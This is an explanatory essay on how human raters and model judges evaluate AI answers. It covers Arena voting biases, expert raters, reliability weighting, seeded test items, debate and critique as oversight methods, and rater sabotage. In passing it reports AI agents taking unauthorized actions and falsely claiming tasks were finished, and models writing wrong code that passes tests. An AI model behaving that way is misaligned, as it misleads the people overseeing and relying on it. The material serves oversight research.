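On the other hand, public votes do contain information about ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a working paper based on Arena data that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. Voters may well reward longer or friendlier answers and still mostly prefer more capable models.

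### Llama 4

In April 2025, a Meta model optimized for these votes ranked second on LMArena. It was an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the one Meta released to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. With style control, the model fell from second to fifth. The public version later ranked 32nd. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast that the released model had "no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower.

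Style control removed only three of the thirty places between the two versions. Ranks exaggerate the difference because many models had almost the same score. Still, length and formatting probably don't explain most of it. Voters may have liked the experimental model's enthusiasm, which the original style control did not measure, and the model fell in the rankings when Arena later controlled for tone and emoji. It may also have been more helpful in ways no style measure captures. The rankings can't show whether Meta's tuning made voters more likely to accept false answers, because nobody checked the answers' accuracy as part of the vote.

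Arena has since corrected for other voting biases unrelated to quality. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in one new format favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. These biases are easy to correct for because anyone can see, for example, which answer was on the left. To correct for a preference for false answers, someone would first have to identify which answers are false.

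The site now also ranks agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, partly by what happens during a task. One ranking from October 2026 counts failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims that the task is finished. A user who sees only the final message could easily miss these failures.

### Expert prompts on Arena

In November 2025, LMArena introduced a separate ranking for the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models, with style control applied to both. In the general ranking, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly level, at 1460 and 1465 points. In the expert ranking, Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440. By the Elo formula, this 105-point gap means voters would prefer Opus 4.5 to Grok 4.1 about 65% of the time, compared with slightly less than half the time on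 general prompts.

The versions of GPT-4o also did worse with expert prompts, losing 18 to 39 points. The drop is suggestive because ordinary users had liked the sycophantic update so much, but older OpenAI models generally did worse on these prompts. Models that reason at length before answering tended to gain, with a median change of +15 points compared with −9 for the others, possibly because difficult questions need more reasoning.

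The main weakness of the comparison is that the questions and the voters change together. A hard question about contract law may expose a weakness in a model that a request for a birthday poem would not. Lay voters judging answers to the same hard question might have preferred the same model as the experts, or they might have been persuaded by the worse one. In MultiPref, experts and crowd workers produced the same ranking of models. LMArena's analysis also doesn't explain how the site identifies expert users, or whether it checks that they know the subject of each prompt.

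A better comparison would have voters of known professions judge the same answers. Scale Labs, part of a data-labeling company, has used job titles from people's resumes to match votes on its comparison platform to professions. With enough votes on shared medical prompts, such data could show whether doctors and accountants choose different answers. To connect any difference to model behavior, developers would still have to train a separate model on each group's choices and count each model's errors.

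## Choosing, testing and weighting raters

A pharmacist can tell whether an answer about lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, gives the right dose, but someone who has never heard of the drug may be a better judge of whether a patient would understand the answer. Developers have to decide which of these judgments they want before they hire raters.

### Which judgments need an expert

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In "extension", they apply the developers' own preferences to cases the developers have no time to judge. In "evidence", they give developers new information about facts or about what a community thinks. In "authority", a representative group settles a question, and developers accept the result even if they disagree. The table adapts Coyne's examples.

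| Question about an answer | Role of the raters | Whom to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Is the medication dose right? | Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject |
| Is the wording offensive? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension | People who choose as the developers would |
| Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | A random or representative sample of the public |

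Most non-experts can be wrong about the correct dose, but if most of them find an explanation written for the public confusing, it hardly matters that a specialist finds it clear.

Coyne also suggests, by the reasoning behind Condorcet's theorem, that majority voting may be defensible for facts, though it backfires on misleading prompts.

Real instructions often mix these roles. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Under one guide, answers should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". Most people can judge warmth in any conversation but accuracy only on subjects they know or can look up.

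Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, with different raters for each. This costs more, and developers still have to decide what to do when the accurate answer is also the colder one.

### Specialist pools

NVIDIA recruited specialists for a public dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics prompts, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for prompts not in English. The requirements for general prompts were lower. More than 6,400 people took part. Three to five of them judged each pair, and each wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

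Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each part of the dataset. They tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model scores a better answer above a worse one.

| Training data | Pairs in the dataset | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
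| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

The science and mathematics data did about as well as the general data, with roughly a quarter as many pairs. Each specialist rating may have been more useful, but the prompts also differed, and the general data may have stopped helping after the first few thousand pairs.

The software engineers' ratings produced a reward model that was poor at judging code. It chose the correct program in 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs, compared with 59.5% for the model trained on general data. The scores are all multiples of 1/42, so the test probably had only 42 pairs, and the models differed by two. Still, coding is where the engineers' data should have helped most. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the guidelines, which asked engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmarks reward only correctness.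 If so, the engineers may have judged well by the criteria they were given.

Specialist data also did not prevent a bias toward longer answers. A reward model trained on all the general, science and code data preferred a short right answer to a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The model trained on other languages fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. General raters may have caused much of the problem, since they supplied more than half of the English data. But the code-only model did even worse on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. It got 52.2% of those pairs right, barely above chance, compared with 94.0% of the pairs where style favored the right answer.

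None of these comparisons isolates expertise, because the parts of the dataset differ in their prompts, size and instructions. Developers could isolate it by having specialists and generalists judge the same pairs, then training a separate reward model on each group's choices. MultiPref nearly has this structure, although its "experts" qualified by education and often disagreed with each other.

HelpSteer3-Preference also shows how a sensible rule for cleaning data can discard expertise. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most and removed the others as outliers. This removes careless ratings, but if only one rater in five notices that a dose is wrong, it removes her rating too. The remaining ratings agreed very closely (weighted kappa of 0.89), partly because the researchers had already removed the outliers.

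### Sending only some prompts to experts

Specialists are expensive, and most prompts don't need them. Suppose one prompt in 20 needs a specialist, who costs ten times as much as a generalist. Compared with using only generalists, using specialists for every prompt would multiply the cost by ten, while using them only where needed would raise it by 45%.

Google's old rule that contractors could skip prompts outside their expertise was a simple form of routing. It works only if raters recognize what they don't know, and a persuasive explanation can make that harder. Skipping may also cost raters money. In the CWA survey of 160 American data workers, two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid while waiting.

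Developers can also let a formula decide which rater should see which pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model that gives each rater a reliability, k:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (r(A) − r(B))))

With k = 1, this is the ordinary formula. A larger k means the rater chooses the answer with the higher reward more consistently, and a rater with k = 0 is guessing. A rater with a negative k would tend to choose the worse answer.

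In this model, one choice provides k² × p × (1 − p) units of information about the reward gap, where p is the chance of choosing A. When two answers are equally good, p is 0.5 for everyone, so a rater with k = 2 provides four times as much information as one with k = 1. When the gap is 4, both raters nearly always choose the better answer, and the more reliable rater's choice provides only about a thirteenth as much information as the other's. The formula therefore favors sending close calls to experts and leaving lopsided pairs to everyone else.

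But a bias that raters share can make a difficult pair look easy. If 90% of non-experts choose a fluent wrong answer, the reward model learns to score that answer much higher than the other, and the formula treats the pair as settled. To find these errors, developers would also have to send experts a random sample of the pairs that look easy.

*Hybrid Preferences* (2024), from the team that built MultiPref, is the best-known experiment on routing preference data. Miranda and colleagues trained a model to predict which mixture of human and AI ratings would produce the best reward model. The chosen mixtures did better than human or AI ratings alone. This is evidence that routing can work, but the choice was between a person and an AI, so it doesn't establish which prompts a lay rater should pass to a specialist.

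### Weighting raters by agreement

If developers can't tell in advance which raters are reliable, they might try to infer it from the ratings. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right answers, typically the majority vote, and estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the right answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

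This works well when most raters are usually right, but it fails when most of them share an error. In the earlier worked example, non-experts choose the right answer 40% of the time and experts 75%. If every right answer were reversed, non-experts would be right 60% of the time and experts 25%. When raters err independently, both situations produce exactly the same pattern of votes, so no analysis of the votes alone can tell them apart.

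If most raters are non-experts, a method that starts from the majority answer will normally settle on the second situation. The usual weight for a vote is the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right. In that situation the weight is 0.41 for a non-expert and −1.10 for an expert, so an expert's vote counts against the answer the expert chose.

Real datasets contain mostly ordinary prompts, which prevents this complete reversal but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose non-experts are right on 85% of ordinary prompts and 40% of misleading ones, while experts are right on 90% and 75%. If one prompt in ten is misleading, non-experts are right 80.5% of the time overall and experts 88.5%. Even if the method estimates these averages perfectly, it gives an expert's vote only 1.4 times the weight of a non-expert's. In a group of one expert and four non-experts, the extra weight never changes the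 majority's verdict, and the group chooses the wrong answer on 56% of misleading prompts.

Estimating reliability separately for each subject may help, and Liu, Shi and Sun describe methods that let it vary with the context. But if most raters are wrong throughout a subject, the votes there again fit both situations equally well.

The Bradley-Terry version has the same weakness. The value of k measures how closely a rater follows the shared reward. If most raters favor fluency, the shared reward will too, and raters who catch errors will look unreliable.

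Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, try to learn each rater's reliability while training the language model itself. Their method treats every label as a blend of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

chance of a label = w × model's probability for that label + (1 − w) / K

K is the number of possible labels and w is the rater's reliability, from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the model and each rater's w together, so labels from apparently unreliable raters gradually lose influence.

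One test used Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labeled as personal attacks or not. With one label per comment, REALM raised the model's accuracy from 84.7% with ordinary training to 92.4%. The researchers had built the pool from the 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers, so REALM would probably help less with a typical pool. It made almost no difference on emotion labels from trained raters of similar quality.

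Ghiasvand and colleagues ran a simulation that comes closer to the problem of shared error. They used questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible answers. One simulated rater was right 90% of the time, and all the others were right 10% of the time. With only two options, these other raters are reliably wrong, although the paper calls them "near-random".

| Simulated raters | Labels that are right | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, REALM |
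|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 46.3% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 26% | 42.4% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 39.5% | 43.6% |

With three raters, REALM came close to the 67.7% scored by a model of the same size trained on correct labels, even though most of REALM's labels were wrong. The labels alone can't explain this. The language model probably already favored the right answers, which helped REALM identify the good rater. As the wrong majority grew, REALM did worse than a coin toss. In a separate run where all three raters labeled every question, training on Dawid and Skene's estimates gave 35.1% accuracy and training on majority votes gave 39.3%.

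So REALM can outperform methods based only on agreement among raters, but it is most useful where the model's own answers are already fairly accurate. It would offer less protection from a wrong explanation that the model also treats as plausible. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on fixed labels, not preference data, and found that its reliability estimates are least accurate when there are two options, as in a preference pair. In the three-rater simulation, it estimated a reliability of 0.28 for the rater who was right 90% of the time.

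### Testing raters with known answers

To tell a reliable majority from a mistaken one, developers need some items whose answers they have checked independently. They can seed these into ordinary work without telling raters which items they are. Even a modest number would help a weighting method estimate which raters are reliable.

A rater who judges entirely by style will pass a test in which the right answers are also the better written ones. A useful test pairs a fluent wrong answer with a plain right one. Some pairs should instead have a fluent right answer and a plain wrong one, or raters could pass by always choosing the plainer answer. To measure how easily explanations persuade raters, developers would also show some raters the same wrong answers without the explanations.

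RM-Bench offers one way to make such items. For its chat questions, it took answers from a strong model, inserted errors as small as a single word, and had people verify which version was correct. Planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than a model's own, so real mistakes that specialists have already caught would be better material. The correct judgment should come from a reference work or a calculation. Testing raters against the developers' own labels, which Coyne identifies as a sign of extension, would mostly measure who agrees with the developers.

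If a rater accepts 12 of 40 seeded wrong answers, the estimated false acceptance rate is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. The rater could be fairly careful or could be accepting almost half of all wrong answers. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 320 seeded wrong answers. If one item in 20 is seeded, that means about 6,400 ratings, or 320 hours at three minutes per rating.

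Developers should therefore be slow to dismiss raters over a few failures. If they drop anyone who accepts four or more of the first ten wrong answers, they will lose 12% of raters whose long-run rate of accepting wrong answers is 20% and keep 38% of those whose rate is 40%.

A whole pool is much quicker to measure than an individual rater. If 100 raters each judge four seeded answers, developers have 400 judgments after about four hours of work per person. If raters accept 30% of the answers, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, assuming the judgments are independent. They won't be quite independent, because a particularly convincing answer fools many people. If ten raters judge each of 40 answers, and ratings of the same answer have a correlation of 0.1, the 400 judgments are equivalent to about 210 independent ones and the margin grows to about 6 points.

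Developers can also use seeded pairs to tell when training is about to make the model worse. They can measure how often the pool chooses the wrong answer in each subject and see whether the rate is near 50%. The worked example reached its tipping point when 71% of raters were non-experts, but developers don't need to know who counts as an expert to measure the pool's error rate. Because the seeded pairs are deliberately misleading, the error rate on them will be higher than on ordinary prompts. Developers would still have to estimate how many of their real prompts are misleading in the same way.

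### What undermines a pool

A rater's qualification helps only if it matches the prompt, and the advanced degrees of Google's "super raters" often would not match. Even requiring a degree in a relevant subject can be too loose, since a chemist may know little about statistics. Testing raters on seeded items in each subject would show whether a credential is useful there.

Instructions can also discourage people from using what they know. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* quotes Google's 2023 guidelines for its Bard chatbot, which allowed raters to judge some answers from current knowledge or a quick web search and stated, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, contractors had to assess Bard's advice on lisinopril doses. A pharmacist might well recognize a wrong dose from memory, but another rater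 would need the kind of check that the guidelines made optional.

Vague instructions can make raters disagree. Coyne argues that when raters are told only to look for "helpful" or "harmless" answers, some may apply company policy, and others their own standards or what they think the public believes. A developer who sees only the disagreement could mistake it for a lack of skill and pay for specialists when a clearer question would have been enough.

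Pay also matters, because workers who earn little and go unpaid between tasks have a reason to finish quickly. The median wage in the CWA survey was $15 an hour, but the survey did not test the quality of ratings.

Some raters use AI to do their work for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for this. One said it happened "all the time", and another admitted doing it. Mercor, a company that had employed two of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't show how common the practice is.

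The contractors who review other people's work look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions prohibit automatic AI detectors as unreliable. Most of these signs come from written comments, so if a rater only clicks on the better answer, speed may be the only clue.

Copying an AI's choice won't necessarily make a rating less accurate, because current models answer many factual questions better than lay raters do. But developers could get the same rating from the model for much less money, and they would wrongly count it as independent human evidence. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will also share its mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers when it acts as a judge. Contractors who ask ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT could therefore feed the model's existing preferences back into its training.

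Cox also spoke to a contractor who worked for several AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably true for many prompts. If careful raters choose the wrong answer 25% of the time and one rating in ten comes from a saboteur who always chooses it, the rate rises to 32.5%, so most ratings still favor the right answer. But if careful raters choose the wrong answer 48% of the time, the same sabotage raises the rate to 53%, and training will favor the wrong answer.

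Ordinary seeded items should expose random choices and sabotage fairly quickly, because both produce far too many failures on easy pairs. They are much worse at catching AI use, since a good chatbot will pass most of them. To catch AI use, developers could seed questions that popular chatbots get wrong but a person with a search engine can answer, and look for raters who make the same mistakes as the chatbots. They would have to replace these questions often, because contractors already post examples in shared Slack channels to ask for advice, and each new model is likely to get some of the old questions right.

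## Changing how raters judge

When developers can't find experts to judge answers, such as pharmacists for drug questions, they can still change what ordinary raters do before choosing an answer. All such changes take time or money, and several that seemed sensible made no difference when researchers tested them.

### Judging first

Raters who have already settled on an answer can compare the model's answer with their own. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a study of trainee teachers at a Chinese university. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, the trainees picked one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. Each scenario came with an AI recommendation, and half of these recommendations were sound. The rest contained a planted error. One such error was inferring that a student who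 rarely spoke in class wasn't engaged, even though the student took notes and finished the assigned work.

One group of 72 students answered, read the recommendation and then answered again. Another group of 76 read the recommendation before answering. When the recommendation was misleading, students who answered first gave both the right plan and the right reason in 53.5% of their final answers, compared with 37.3% for the other group. They also copied the misleading recommendation in full less often (25.8% compared with 46.8%). When the recommendation was sound, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2%.

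On those figures, judging first helps overall if more than about 6% of recommendations are misleading. But the estimate for sound recommendations is imprecise. The data are compatible with a loss of about 12 points on those, and judging first would then help overall only if more than about 43% of recommendations were misleading.

Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions, a technique borrowed from medicine and aviation. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early test with AI advice, found that they reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people liked them less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Too much friction can also raise mental load and lower performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

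Forcing people to think doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such steps made the bias worse. Raters who are paid per task and short of time may well benefit as little as people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

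Committing to an answer also makes people less likely to accept a better one. In an experiment with 27 participants, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after adjustment for whether the AI was right. That would lower a 60% chance of switching to about 47%.

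Another option is to show raters the AI's answer only when it differs from their own. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was correct on about 92.5% of the pairs. When people answered alone first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, their final accuracy was 93.2%, which was not detectably better than when they saw every AI answer from the start.

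The method failed when people and the AI made the same mistake. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people gave the same wrong answer on their own, so they saw no warning. Counting those cases, they ended up agreeing with a wrong verdict in 2.8% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw every verdict. The check would also miss errors that come from a misconception the rater and model share.

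The bigger difficulty is that many raters can't answer the question at all. Yan's students had some training and four options to choose from, but someone who has never heard of lisinopril can only guess at a dose. Jones and colleagues found that people with no firm view were persuaded of wrong answers about as easily as right ones. Even on a task that lay people could attempt, Xu and colleagues found that order had no detectable effect on accuracy.

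Non-expert raters could read a source before they read the model's answer. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing the summary. A rater who reads the relevant page of a drug reference before the model's answer might be similarly hard to persuade, if they can understand the page.

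### Splitting the judgment

A rater who gives one overall verdict can let a pleasant tone make up for a wrong fact. Scoring accuracy and style separately reveals this, but only if the rater notices the wrong fact. Wu and Aji's crowd workers scored accuracy separately and still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Checking one claim at a time against a source is easier for raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having crowd workers judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Different groups of workers saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdict was right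 for only 60.5% of them.

Showing workers only search results and quotations, without the assistant's reasoning or verdict, worked best. When the hidden verdict was right, these workers judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0% compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the assistant was right, but lowered it significantly below the unaided level when the assistant was wrong. Overall, workers who saw the full output did no better than workers without help.

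This is one of the most useful results for anyone designing a rating task, because the workers were doing a real rater's job and the remedy was to show them the evidence without the argument. But the method is slow. Workers got through about 14 sentences an hour, so a 20-sentence answer would take nearly an hour and a half.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps partly because the better workers had stayed. Quotations no longer detectably helped workers on the difficult sentences, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

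Splitting the AI's advice into parts helped less. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues gave some people separate advice for each kind of information in a listing. These people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 63.1% of cases, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. The figure was 66.9% when people saw explanations as well as the separate advice. The gain came from people following the AI more often, not from judging its advice better.

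Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and leave the checking to others. In the simplest version, an expert writes the correct answer once, and checkers only have to say whether each response matches it. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) had both people and a model, GPT-4o, check 1,000 responses this way. The people and GPT-4o agreed on all of the mathematics responses and 98.2% of the factual ones, but on only 84.3% of the graduate-level science ones.

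A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, extends this to questions with no single right answer. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), three annotators checked responses criterion by criterion and agreed about 90% of the time. But concrete criteria are easier to apply than broad ones. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave three researchers and a model judge the same rubric, covering qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Their scores correlated at only 0.34, although they typically differed by less than a point on a ten-point scale.

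Expert knowledge doesn't remove the disagreement either. In *RECITE* (2026), ten domain experts used a fixed rubric to judge whether sets of eligibility criteria were equivalent, and their weighted kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a rubric is right, because if the expert who wrote it forgot to list a dangerous drug interaction, everyone who applies the rubric will miss that interaction.

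### Arguments from both sides

Quotations don't help much when a rater can't tell what is missing from them. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

The first tests of debate with people were discouraging. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about short stories, and then to rebut each other. Judges saw quotations from the story and could skim it within a five-minute limit. The arguments and rebuttals did not significantly change the judges' accuracy, and neither had a single round of arguments in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension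 Questions* (2022).

Later researchers hid the story from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team, and judges could see only the passages that debaters quoted. The researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate, but the advantage vanished when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear benefit with AI debaters. They used stronger models, strict word limits and a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified.

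Two newer experiments tested debate without a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters.

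The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer. For the two newer experiments, "no help" means the debate group's answers before the debate.

| Experiment | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
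| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Comparing debate with a single adviser is a weak test, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time and nobody contradicts it. A stricter test is whether people do better with a debate than by themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made both comparisons on nine tasks, with AI models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every kind of task. It clearly beat answering alone only when the judge couldn't see a text that contained the answer. On subjects such as mathematics and science, where the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, the gain over answering alone was small or absent.

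Debate experiments that hide a passage from the judge imitate only part of what non-experts lack. The judge doesn't know one story but is competent in everything else, and can understand the right quotation as soon as a debater produces it. Someone who has never studied pharmacology can read a genuine sentence about how the kidneys clear a drug and still not know what it implies about the dose. Both debaters have also read the few thousand words that settle a question about the story, while a medical question may depend on trials that contradict each other. The experiments are harder than real rating in one respect, since a rater can often look things up.

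The newer experiments come closer to testing people who really lack knowledge, and their results are more modest. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate mainly stopped people from abandoning right answers. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. But each task took about 11 minutes, and debate's advantage over the adviser among people with skeptical views could have been due to chance.

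The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate and 80 heard a single adviser. The debate group's score improved significantly, but it started below 50% because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. The group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. Its nine-point lead over the single-adviser group could also easily be due to chance.

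Combining several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Developers who collect preference pairs may already have much of the benefit of debate. If two answers disagree and each includes its reasons, the rater has read a case for both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared two independent arguments with a debate, using a model as judge. On easy questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one argument, 82.2% with two independent arguments and 82.5% with a debate. On hard questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. Debate's lead over two independent arguments was larger on hard questions, but rebuttals may not be the reason, because the judge was about as accurate after one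 round of debate as after two. Comparing a pair of answers also doesn't help the rater catch an error that both contain.

### One good critique

A simpler alternative is to have a model write a single critique of each answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested this on code with CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults. People using CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working without it. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

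In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one, using five pairs of models. In three pairs, the critic lowered the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject noticeably more right answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. One critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

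Human raters could fall into the same habit, since a critique is another fluent explanation that they may be unable to evaluate. A critic should therefore have to point to something raters can check, such as an input that crashes the program or a sentence in a reference work.

### Removing persuasive style

Developers could have a model rewrite both answers at the same length and in the same flat tone before raters see them, then record each rater's choice as a preference between the originals. This would remove any advantage from length or tone, but a misleading answer could still persuade raters. Yan had experts check that the sound and misleading recommendations were similar in length, tone and professionalism, and students who read the misleading ones first still copied them in full nearly half the time. Those students saw one recommendation at a time, so matching the style might help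 more when raters compare two answers directly.

Rewriting an answer can also destroy information, because the model doing it may correct mistakes or remove a self-contradiction that would have warned the rater. It may be better to match the wording to the answering model's own confidence, which helped people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues.

Developers can also leave the answers unchanged and correct the reward afterward. Arena's formula for adjusting its rankings for style works for a reward model too, if the rewards of the two answers replace the models' strengths. Developers estimate the rewards together with γ, the weight raters give to length, then train the language model on the rewards alone.

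Suppose a wrong answer has 300 words and the right one has 100. Then z, the difference in length divided by the combined length, is 200 / 400, or 0.5. If raters choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the total gap is 0.41. With γ = 0.8, length accounts for γ × z, or 0.40, of that gap, which leaves almost nothing for the wrong answer's reward. In the earlier example with only non-expert raters and β = 5, training would then leave the share of wrong answers at about 31% instead of raising it to 76%.

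As in Arena's rankings, the correction also takes credit away from answers that are long for a good reason, such as a necessary warning. It covers only the features that developers measure, so training can still reward an assured tone after they correct for length, and precise-looking numbers after they correct for tone too. A correction aimed at the error itself would require knowing which answers are wrong, as would the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose.

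### Tests and model judges

Developers can check some answers without relying on a rater's opinion. They can run a program against tests, compare a number with a known result, or put a mathematical proof through a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows. Good writing doesn't affect the results of these checks, but they can still test the wrong thing. For example, the models trained by Wen and colleagues wrote incorrect programs that passed simple tests. Someone also has to make sure that the statement given to the proof checker is the one the user asked about.

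Where no such check exists, developers increasingly use another model as the judge, which is often more accurate than lay raters. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority votes. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people rated the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, about 15%, and the AI rated the rest. It reached 91.3% when those people also saw the quotations. This division of work matters more as models improve, because few specialists can check the hardest answers, and it lets them spend their time on the cases where the AI is unsure.

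Agreement with people is a weaker reason to trust a model judge. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), o3 matched the crowd workers' average score better than individual workers matched the average of the others. The paper suggests that the workers may have lacked domain knowledge or time. A judge that accurately reproduces the crowd's average will also reproduce any bias the crowd shares.

Model judges can be persuaded too. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of questions correctly by itself and 76.6% after hearing a single adviser. Debate helped GPT-5.2, which rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but made no significant difference to most other models. Panels of seven judges did no better than panels of three. When copies of one model discussed a question, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

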